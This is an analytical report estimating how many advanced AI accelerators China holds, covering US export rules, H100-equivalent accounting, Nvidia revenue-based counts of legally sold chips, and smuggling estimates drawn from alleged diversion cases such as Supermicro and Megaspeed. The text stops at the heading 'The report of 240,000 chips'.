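# How many advanced AI chips China holds: estimating legal, stockpiled and smuggled accelerators

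## The chips, the export rules and the units of counting

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). China nevertheless has many AI chips. Chinese companies bought some before the restrictions took hold, bought weaker versions that the American designer Nvidia made to fit the rules, and got others through smugglers. Nobody publishes a count, but anyone judging whether the restrictions work, or how far Chinese developers can go with the hardware they have, needs to know roughly how many chips China holds.

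Researchers' estimates of China's chips differ several-fold, partly because so little is known about smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. But much of the spread comes from definitions. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to add up every source of supply. It counted almost 2 million legally purchased foreign chips, which have the computing power of about 460,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick. Adding smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad brings the total to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The three figures measure different things and are compatible,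 but they are easy to mistake for rival estimates.

### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the chips covered here are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Running the model means repeatedly multiplying inputs by these weights and adding the results, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. How fast it works depends on the speed of its arithmetic, the speed at which its memory delivers weights to the arithmetic units (memory bandwidth), and the speed of its links to other chips (interconnect).

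Training sets a model's weights. The chips process enormous amounts of text in large batches, so each weight loaded from memory is used in many calculations. This makes arithmetic speed the main limit. A large model also needs thousands of chips working together. Each chip processes a share of the data, and all of them must combine their corrections to the weights before the next step can begin, so even fast chips sit idle if the links between them are slow.

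Inference, the running of a finished model, is usually limited by memory rather than arithmetic. The model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read all the weights again while doing only a few simple operations on each weight. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Hopper generation as 4.8 terabytes per second. If a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with that bandwidth can read them at most 48 times a second, so a single user can receive at most 48 pieces of text a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. An operator can use the idle arithmetic capacity by serving many users from each reading, but memory usually remains the constraint.

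A chip can be poor at training and good at inference. One such chip, the H20, accounts for most of the units China bought legally and causes much of the difficulty in counting China's chips.

### Which chips were legal, and when

Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell are the three successive Nvidia generations that matter here. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, each designed to comply with the American export rules in force at the time.

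| Chip | Generation | When US rules allowed its sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | Ampere | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | Hopper | Never |
| H800 | Hopper | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | Hopper | After October 2023 until April 2025; again from July 2025, though Beijing discouraged purchases |
| H200 | Hopper | Policy change announced December 2025; case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
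| B200, B300 | Blackwell | Never |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the two main rules on 7 October 2022 and 17 October 2023, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The first applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. Chinese companies could buy them freely for a year.

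According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the second rule dropped link speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. The A800 and H800 lost their exemption because they had kept their arithmetic speed.

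Nvidia then cut arithmetic speed instead. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but its high memory bandwidth suits it to inference. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and cleared it that summer. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* places that clearance half a year before the H200's. By then, much of the resistance to sales came from Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

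The H200 is a full-strength Hopper chip, and clearing it was a larger step. President Trump announced the clearance in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, a third party must test the chips in the United States, buyers must pass screening, and chips that enter the United States on their way to China incur a 25% tariff. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Chinese officials told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

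On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It was Nvidia's decision, not a change in the law. Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* described the H200 and H20 as still open to vetted Chinese buyers that month, and Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, as off limits.

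The law did change two days later, on 19 November 2026, when a separate BIS rule took effect. The rule restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which chips leave their declared buyer or destination on the way to China.

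### Deciding what to count

An estimator has to decide before looking at any data whether to count a stock or a flow. The CNAS smuggling figure is a flow of chips that entered China in 2024, while ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a stock built up since 2020, so dividing one by the other does not give the smuggled share of China's chips. A stock estimate should also subtract chips that have failed, which ChinaTalk notes it does not do.

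The chips' location causes more confusion. China's holdings, in the strict sense, are the chips physically in mainland China at a given date, whether running or idle. But Chinese companies also have remote access to chips abroad, which they can rent in a Malaysian data center, for example, and use over the network. ChinaTalk counts remote access as part of "China's compute", where it made up more than a third of the total in April 2026 and about a fifth in the newer model behind ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Rented chips should be included in a study of what Chinese developers can train, but not in a study of how well border controls work.

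The rules on remote access have also changed. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes that guidance. Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States.

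BIS also now maintains that its October 2023 rule already covered rented computing power, because it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this reading will surprise many companies, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention such services, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Until November 2026, the industry treated remote access as legal and BIS did not enforce a ban on it.

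Some chips fall between the two categories because a Chinese company owns them but keeps them abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that when the first H200s reached China, most of each company's US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Such chips add to the resources of a company like ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but not to holdings.

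An estimator must also choose whether to count chips that have been bought or only those that have been installed. By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. An estimate of China's H200s could therefore be 750,000, 600,000 or some tens of thousands, depending on whether it counts chips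 licensed for sale, chips stored in Hong Kong or chips in data centers.

Hong Kong complicates the count further because American export law treats it as part of China. The 600,000 chips there have arrived in China under BIS rules but are not yet among mainland holdings. The figure is also uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in another quarter, or it had not booked them yet, or the number of chips in Hong Kong is too high.

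### H100-equivalents

The remaining choice is whether to count chips at all. An A100 from 2020 and a B200 from 2025 are each one chip, yet the second does about eight times as much arithmetic per second. Most estimators therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), a method that ChinaTalk takes from the research group Epoch AI. One divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of one Nvidia H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

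H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

"8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip represents each number, and the 8-bit formats appear in specifications as FP8 and INT8. ChinaTalk lists both the number of chips and their total H100e for each model, so dividing H100e by chips gives the conversion factor. Its 197,789 A100s correspond to 62,363 H100e, or about 0.32 each. The A800 has the same factor. An H800 counts as 1.0 because Nvidia kept its arithmetic speed the same as the H100's. An H200 also counts as 1.0, and a B200 counts as about 2.5.

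An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e), so the same ChinaTalk figure for H20s can be reported as 1,495,352 chips or 223,658 H100e. The choice of unit also changes which purchases look important, because ChinaTalk's H20s outnumber its H800s by almost thirteen to one but amount to less than twice as many H100e.

American regulators use a similar unit, "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold at 12 million of these units per data center or group of linked data centers, which ChinaTalk equates with roughly 760 H100s. That is about 15,800 units per H100. Dividing by 8 bits gives about 1,970 trillion operations per second, or about 2 petaFLOPs.

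Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so it should reach about 5 petaFLOPs in 8-bit arithmetic. ChinaTalk's article on unequal compute lists it at 10 petaFLOPs, which matches its speed in 4-bit arithmetic. Treating the 10 as an 8-bit figure would give every Blackwell chip twice its proper weight in an estimate.

### What peak speed leaves out

The 4-bit figure matters because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. A B200 is worth closer to five H100s than two and a half if the model tolerates the lower precision. Models often do during inference, and ChinaTalk reports that developers have begun to train with 4-bit numbers as well. Counting chips by their 8-bit speed leaves out this gain, so it undervalues the newest chips, which reach China only through smugglers.

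The unit also leaves out interconnect speed, so an H800 counts as a whole H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed its links. Grunewald and Fist put the real loss at 10 to 30% for the chips that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek bought before October 2023. The loss tends to grow with the number of chips working together, because data moves much more slowly between chips than within them. By ChinaTalk's figures, a group of eight B200s has a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second and a network bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second.

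ChinaTalk illustrates the consequence with two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly connected in a few large data centers. The other has about 7 million, most of them H20s and older hardware, with only 50,000 of the newest, scattered over several sites. At the factors given above, neither list quite reaches 2 million, but the two are roughly equal. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models, however many chips the second added. It was responding to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had asked on a podcast why China could not simply put four or ten times as many chips together.

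ChinaTalk is right about the direction of the effect, but its "cannot" is stronger than the evidence supports. DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which have slower links, and the results were good enough that many commentators declared the export controls a failure. Engineers can evidently work around part of the handicap, but this example does not show how much of it they could work around with chips as weak in arithmetic as the H20.

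H100e does not account for software or support, which are even harder to quantify. Of 22 notable models that Grunewald and Fist count as developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training. Immature software is one likely reason, though short supply and weaker hardware would produce the same pattern. Smuggled Nvidia chips have good software but no service contract, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well a large cluster of them can run without repairs from Nvidia.

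Of the things H100e leaves out, memory bandwidth matters most for China, because of the H20. ChinaTalk concedes that H100e is better suited to measuring training strength, and calls the H20 "arguably more powerful than the H100" for inference, although H100e counts it as less than a sixth of an H100. Grunewald and Fist account for this by using the share of its peak speed that a chip attains in real work, called utilization or, more exactly, model FLOP/s utilization. (Utilization can also mean the share of installed chips that are switched on and working.) They assume that an H100 attains 12% of its peak in inference and 40% in training, and that an H20 attains 80% and 60%. The H20's utilization is higher because its arithmetic is slow enough for its memory to keep up.

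Multiplying peak speed by utilization gives the useful speed of each chip, here with the H100's peak set to 1:

| | H100 | H20 | Worth of one H20 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Useful speed in training | 1.00 × 40% = 0.40 | 0.15 × 60% = 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Useful speed in inference | 1.00 × 12% = 0.12 | 0.15 × 80% = 0.12 | 1.0 |

An H20 is therefore worth about 1.5 times its H100e value in training and almost seven times that value in inference. The 1.5 million H20s that amount to 224,000 H100e at peak speed would do the work of about 335,000 H100s in training and about 1.5 million in inference.

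The unit also affects how important smuggling looks. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, and they cite a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped 1 million H20s there that year. If one treats the smuggled chips as H100s and excludes Chinese-made chips, smuggling supplied 48% of the two groups' combined peak speed, 38% of their useful training capacity and 12% of their useful inference capacity.

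The utilization figures are assumptions, however, and the result is sensitive to them. Grunewald and Fist cite a ByteDance paper on training large models and an article on clusters of 100,000 H100s, so the training percentages are better supported than the inference ones. Utilization in inference varies considerably with the model and with how many users the operator serves at once. If an H100 reached 24% of its peak in inference instead of 12%, and the H20 stayed at 80%, each H20 would do half the work of an H100, and the 1.5 million H20s would match about 750,000 H100s.

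## Counting legally sold and stockpiled chips from company revenue

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it sells to China, but as a listed company it must report its revenue every quarter. Dividing revenue by price gives a rough chip count, so legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's holdings. ChinaTalk is more confident in its count of legally purchased chips than in its counts of smuggled, Chinese-made or rented ones.

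### From revenue to chips

ChinaTalk took its sales figures from Epoch AI, which starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data center division. That revenue was $115.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Nvidia splits it into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue, $102.3 billion, and assumes that 95 to 99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

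Epoch AI then splits compute revenue among chip models. Nvidia rarely gives a breakdown, so Epoch AI infers one from what executives tell investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data center sales. For the models made for China, Epoch AI relies mainly on China's share of revenue. It attributes about 20% of compute revenue to the A800 and H800 combined until October 2023, and about 13% to the H20 from February 2024 to April 2025.

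Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives the count:

number of chips = compute revenue × the model's share ÷ average price per chip

The prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses ranges of $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100, $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800, and $10,000 to $15,000 for an H20 in 2024. Its central price for each chip is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product.

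In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s (its Hopper chips) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. His figures are a rare check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The Hopper estimate is close partly because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices in light of Huang's figures. The comparison is also of little use for judging the model's estimates for China, because both of Huang's totals exclude sales there.

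### The H20 worked in full

Nvidia reported its H20 revenue directly for one quarter, the three months to 27 April 2025, when it was $4.6 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). Estimating H20 revenue for the year before that requires applying Epoch AI's 13% share.

| | February 2024 to January 2025 | February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 revenue | 13% of $102.3 billion = $13.3 billion | $4.6 billion (reported) |
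| Assumed average price | $12,200 | $11,400 |
| Number of H20s | 1.09 million | 0.40 million |

The two periods add up to $17.9 billion and about 1.5 million chips. ChinaTalk's figure is 1,495,352, but the estimate is only precise to about two digits.

The count depends on the assumed price. China bought 1.79 million H20s if every one sold at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, and 1.24 million if every one sold at the top. The count may also be too high because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and dividing a server's full price by the price of a chip overstates how many chips it contains. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small, because one 2023 article implies that server parts made up less than 10% of data center revenue. It also widened its price ranges to allow for the effect.

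### Which revenue counts as Chinese

The 13% share is also an assumption. Epoch AI bases it on China's share of Nvidia's total revenue, which depends on how Nvidia assigns sales to countries. Until late 2025, Nvidia used the customer's billing address. It then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years. On the new basis, Chinese customers accounted for $25.0 billion, or 19%, of Nvidia's $130.5 billion in revenue in the year to January 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026). Applying 19% to compute revenue would give 1.6 million H20s for that year, instead of 1.1 million.

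Neither revenue by billing address nor revenue by headquarters shows where the chips went. Billing addresses tend to understate Chinese purchases because a Chinese company can pay through an office elsewhere. For February to July 2025, NVIDIA first reported $8.3 billion of Chinese revenue by billing address, and NVIDIA (2026) later put the same six months at $13.6 billion by headquarters. The headquarters figure overstates what reached data centers in mainland China because it includes gaming cards and chips that Chinese companies install abroad. From May to July 2025, NVIDIA sold no H20s to customers based in China but still received $4.0 billion in revenue from customers headquartered there.

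Nvidia's Singapore revenue shows that a billing address can be a poor guide to where chips go. In that same quarter, Nvidia billed $10.2 billion to Singapore, 22% of its revenue. Nvidia said in its filing that customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing and that the products almost always ship elsewhere. Orders from US-based customers made up over 99% of the export-controlled data center revenue billed to Singapore. Counting the Singapore revenue as chips bound for China would therefore greatly overstate China's supply, although knowing who placed an order does not rule out later diversion.

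The quarter with reported H20 revenue provides a test of the 13%. Subtracting the later quarter from Nvidia's half-year figures gives Chinese revenue for February to April 2025 of $5.5 billion by billing address and $9.7 billion by headquarters. H20 sales of $4.6 billion were 83% of the first figure and 48% of the second. If the same proportions held in the preceding year, H20 sales would have been $14.1 billion based on billing address or $11.9 billion based on headquarters, compared with $13.3 billion in the table. Both results may be somewhat low because the new rule stopped H20 sales before the quarter ended. Even so, they support 13% for the H20 and suggest that the 19% includes substantial sales of other products.

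### The legal total

ChinaTalk applied Epoch AI's data to every foreign chip that Chinese companies could buy legally up to April 2026, when it published its tally.

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 582 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,523 |
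| Total | about 1.97 million | about 463,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e and attributes most of its width to the A100. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide but didn't publish how many it sold or what fraction went to China, so both must be estimated. It sold the A800, H800 and H20 almost entirely to China, so estimating those sales from revenue doesn't require guessing China's share. The exceptions are small, such as the roughly $650 million of H20s Nvidia sold to a customer outside China in mid-2025, perhaps 57,000 chips at Epoch AI's price.

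The A100 count is uncertain and probably too low. Nvidia began shipping the chip in June 2020, and ChinaTalk presents its figure as two years of purchases, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the Nvidia data go back only to 2022. At Epoch AI's central price, those 197,789 A100s would have cost $2.4 billion, or 21% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2023. That is close to China's 19% share of data center sales while the A800 and H800 were legal, so the figure looks more like one year's purchases than two. The count may not be missing many chips, since demand for AI chips was at its lowest when the A100 came out, according to ChinaTalk.

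AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in these chips, contributes little to the total, and the evidence for its contribution is limited. AMD does not regularly report AI chip revenue separately from server processor revenue, so Epoch AI works from a few disclosures, such as the statement that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether AMD shipped the MI308X, its China model, in high volume before the April 2025 controls blocked it and AMD recorded an $800 million charge. ChinaTalk's conversion also looks wrong. It counts an MI308X as 0.66 of an H100, more than four times as much as an H20, though it describes the two chips as equivalents and AMD designed the MI308X to comply with the same export rules. If each MI308X counted the same as an H20, the 32,500 chips would amount to 4,900 H100e, and the legal total would fall by less than 4%.

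### Stockpiles and undelivered orders

Stockpiled chips are those that Chinese companies bought legally before a ban or ordered early because they expected one. A revenue-based count already includes them if Nvidia delivered them. Adding a separate stockpile figure to legal sales would count the same chips twice.

Nvidia's accounts contain some evidence of a rush before the H20 ban. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the chip now needed a license. In the ten weeks or so before that date, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, and it had another $2.5 billion that it could no longer ship that quarter. The total of $7.1 billion is more than twice the average quarter of the previous year. But ordinary growth could account for much of the increase. *Nvidia beats on Q1 revenue* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to miss out on about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter,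 so the high demand was not brief. A rush before the October 2023 ban would be harder to detect, because Epoch AI assigns the A800 and H800 a steady share of about 20% through late 2023, which would smooth out any surge in the final weeks.

The April 2025 ban prevented Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter to Chinese companies that had ordered them. At $11,400 each, that is about 220,000 chips. Including them would make the H20 count 15% too high.

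Nvidia also recorded a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and supplies it had committed to buy, $1 billion less than it first estimated, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025). In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company tied the charge to orders received before 9 April and complained that the rule gave it no grace period to sell its inventory. None of that stock belongs in a count of China's chips. Dividing the charge by the selling price would not give the number of H20s left over, because the charge reflects what the goods cost Nvidia and partly covers purchases it had yet to make.

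Permission to resume H20 sales to China added few chips to the total. In August 2025, NVIDIA said in its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licenses but that it had shipped nothing under them. According to VectorShift's summary of the next call, H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, enough for some 4,000 chips. The estimate of 1.5 million H20s is therefore still reasonable.

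### H200s and newer orders

ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its tally. The gap between chips approved and chips delivered is much larger for the H200 than it was for the H20. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reported that Beijing had approved orders for some 400,000 H200s in January 2026, about half as many as the American licenses allowed. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that companies including ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each.

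Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales in December 2025. That fits deliveries of 10,000 chips each to a handful of companies. Small quantities also came through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story.

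Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 would pay for roughly 94,000 H200s at $25,600 each, Epoch AI's 2025 price for Hopper chips. The true number may be smaller because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, according to Financial Express. Even so, Nvidia seems to have sold more H200s than entered the mainland, which would make sense if buyers had to keep many of them in Hong Kong.

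Nvidia may not have sold most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which could explain why their number doesn't match that revenue. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*, again citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia still holds an estimated 500,000 H200s made mainly for China.

Adding Grunewald's 40,000 H200s raises the legal total from about 460,000 to 500,000 H100e. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would more than double it, so Beijing's decision on them affects the total more than the uncertainty about prices and A100s combined. Nvidia's halt to Hopper shipments may have settled the question for now. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company's forecast for the following quarter assumes no data center compute revenue from China.

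CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The cards' combined list price is over $35 billion, about twice what Nvidia earned from the H20. The tally does not cover them because Epoch AI does not track graphics cards sold for purposes other than data center AI. The cards are only on order so far, but if Nvidia delivers them and the buyers use them to run AI models, a count limited to data center accelerators will understate China's legal supply.

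### Worn-out and idle chips

Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI subtracts failed or retired chips, so both totals are too high. Epoch AI argues that the error is small worldwide because sales have grown so fast that most chips are recent. The argument is weaker for China, whose legal purchases nearly stopped in April 2025. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. By December 2026 every legally bought A100 was more than four years old, and every A800 and H800 was more than three. These three models make up 47% of ChinaTalk's legal H100e. If a fifth of them no longer worked, the total would fall by about 43,000 H100e, or 9%. The H20s are younger, and companies that cannot easily buy replacements have good reason to keep old chips running.

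Idle chips count as holdings even though they contribute no computing power. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready for installation, but a data center may then take months to bring them online. The H200s in Hong Kong could wait much longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the city does not have the electricity to run them.

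## Estimating smuggled chips from known cases of diversion

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's accounts as ordinary sales outside China, so researchers cannot identify them from revenue. They can instead start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many more are likely. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

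Epoch AI first lists the alleged cases and the number of chips in each. It then reduces the total, because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some diverted chips never reached China. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled chips that appears in indictments or press investigations:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is accurate ÷ detection rate

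If investigators have found one smuggled chip in four, for example, the true total is four times what they found.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI's database, published in April 2026, contains twelve cases. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea; co-founder's trial set for March 2027 |
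| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under criminal investigation; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore, which the company denies |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Seven smaller cases | 11,300 | 10,900 | Mostly press reports about individual brokers |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

The entries do not add up exactly because Epoch AI rounds them. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89% of the total in H100e. Their share is this large partly because Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips and four-fifths of the Megaspeed chips were B200s, which count as 2.5 H100s each. If the 80,000 Supermicro chips were all H100s or H200s, the Supermicro estimate would fall from 141,000 to 80,000 H100e.

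Epoch AI's central assumptions are that 80% of what the sources allege is accurate and that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. Applied directly to the 282,000 H100e, they give 282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000. The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 |

At the central values, every H100e in the database adds 3.2 H100e to the estimate, so an error in one large case causes an error about three times as large in the total.

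### Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and outside broker Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, declared itself the end user, and had the servers repackaged and sent on to China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's auditors, and later used some of them for a US government inspection.

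Prosecutors explicitly trace only part of the $2.5 billion to China, alleging that servers worth at least $510 million went there between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, Epoch AI relies on the indictment's allegation that the buyer could not store or use so many servers and that "most" of them went to China. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars, $510 million would pay for about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of what the database lists for the case. Epoch AI models the value of servers sent to China as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, or roughly 70,000 to 141,000 H100e.

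The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok company. According to Grunewald, the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This circumstantial evidence supports the claim that most of the servers went elsewhere.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea makes the scheme's existence hard to dispute, but it does not show how many chips reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and a board-led investigation found no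 evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* names Alibaba as the alleged recipient of the servers, which Alibaba denies receiving.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, is weaker and consists mainly of chips that an audit did not find. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Epoch AI entered the other 50,000 in its database.

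Nvidia has since revised its account, saying that after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but Grunewald notes that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

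An earlier inspection is equally ambiguous. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*, citing The New York Times, reports that a US official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia in 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. Megaspeed could have been waiting to install it or preparing to ship it elsewhere.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to sell it American technology. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the official reason was a "significant risk" that the listed companies were involved in diversion or would become involved. A significant risk is a lower standard than proof, and the listing gives no number of chips. The Justice Department is leading a parallel criminal investigation,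 according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

If Nvidia is right that the chips are all accounted for, Megaspeed does not belong in the database. Removing it cuts the total by about two-fifths, from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e, and lowers the simple estimate at 25% detection from about 900,000 to 550,000. The dispute over one company's inventory therefore changes the estimate by about 350,000 H100e, equal to three-quarters of all the foreign chips in ChinaTalk's legal total.

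### The report of 240,000 chips

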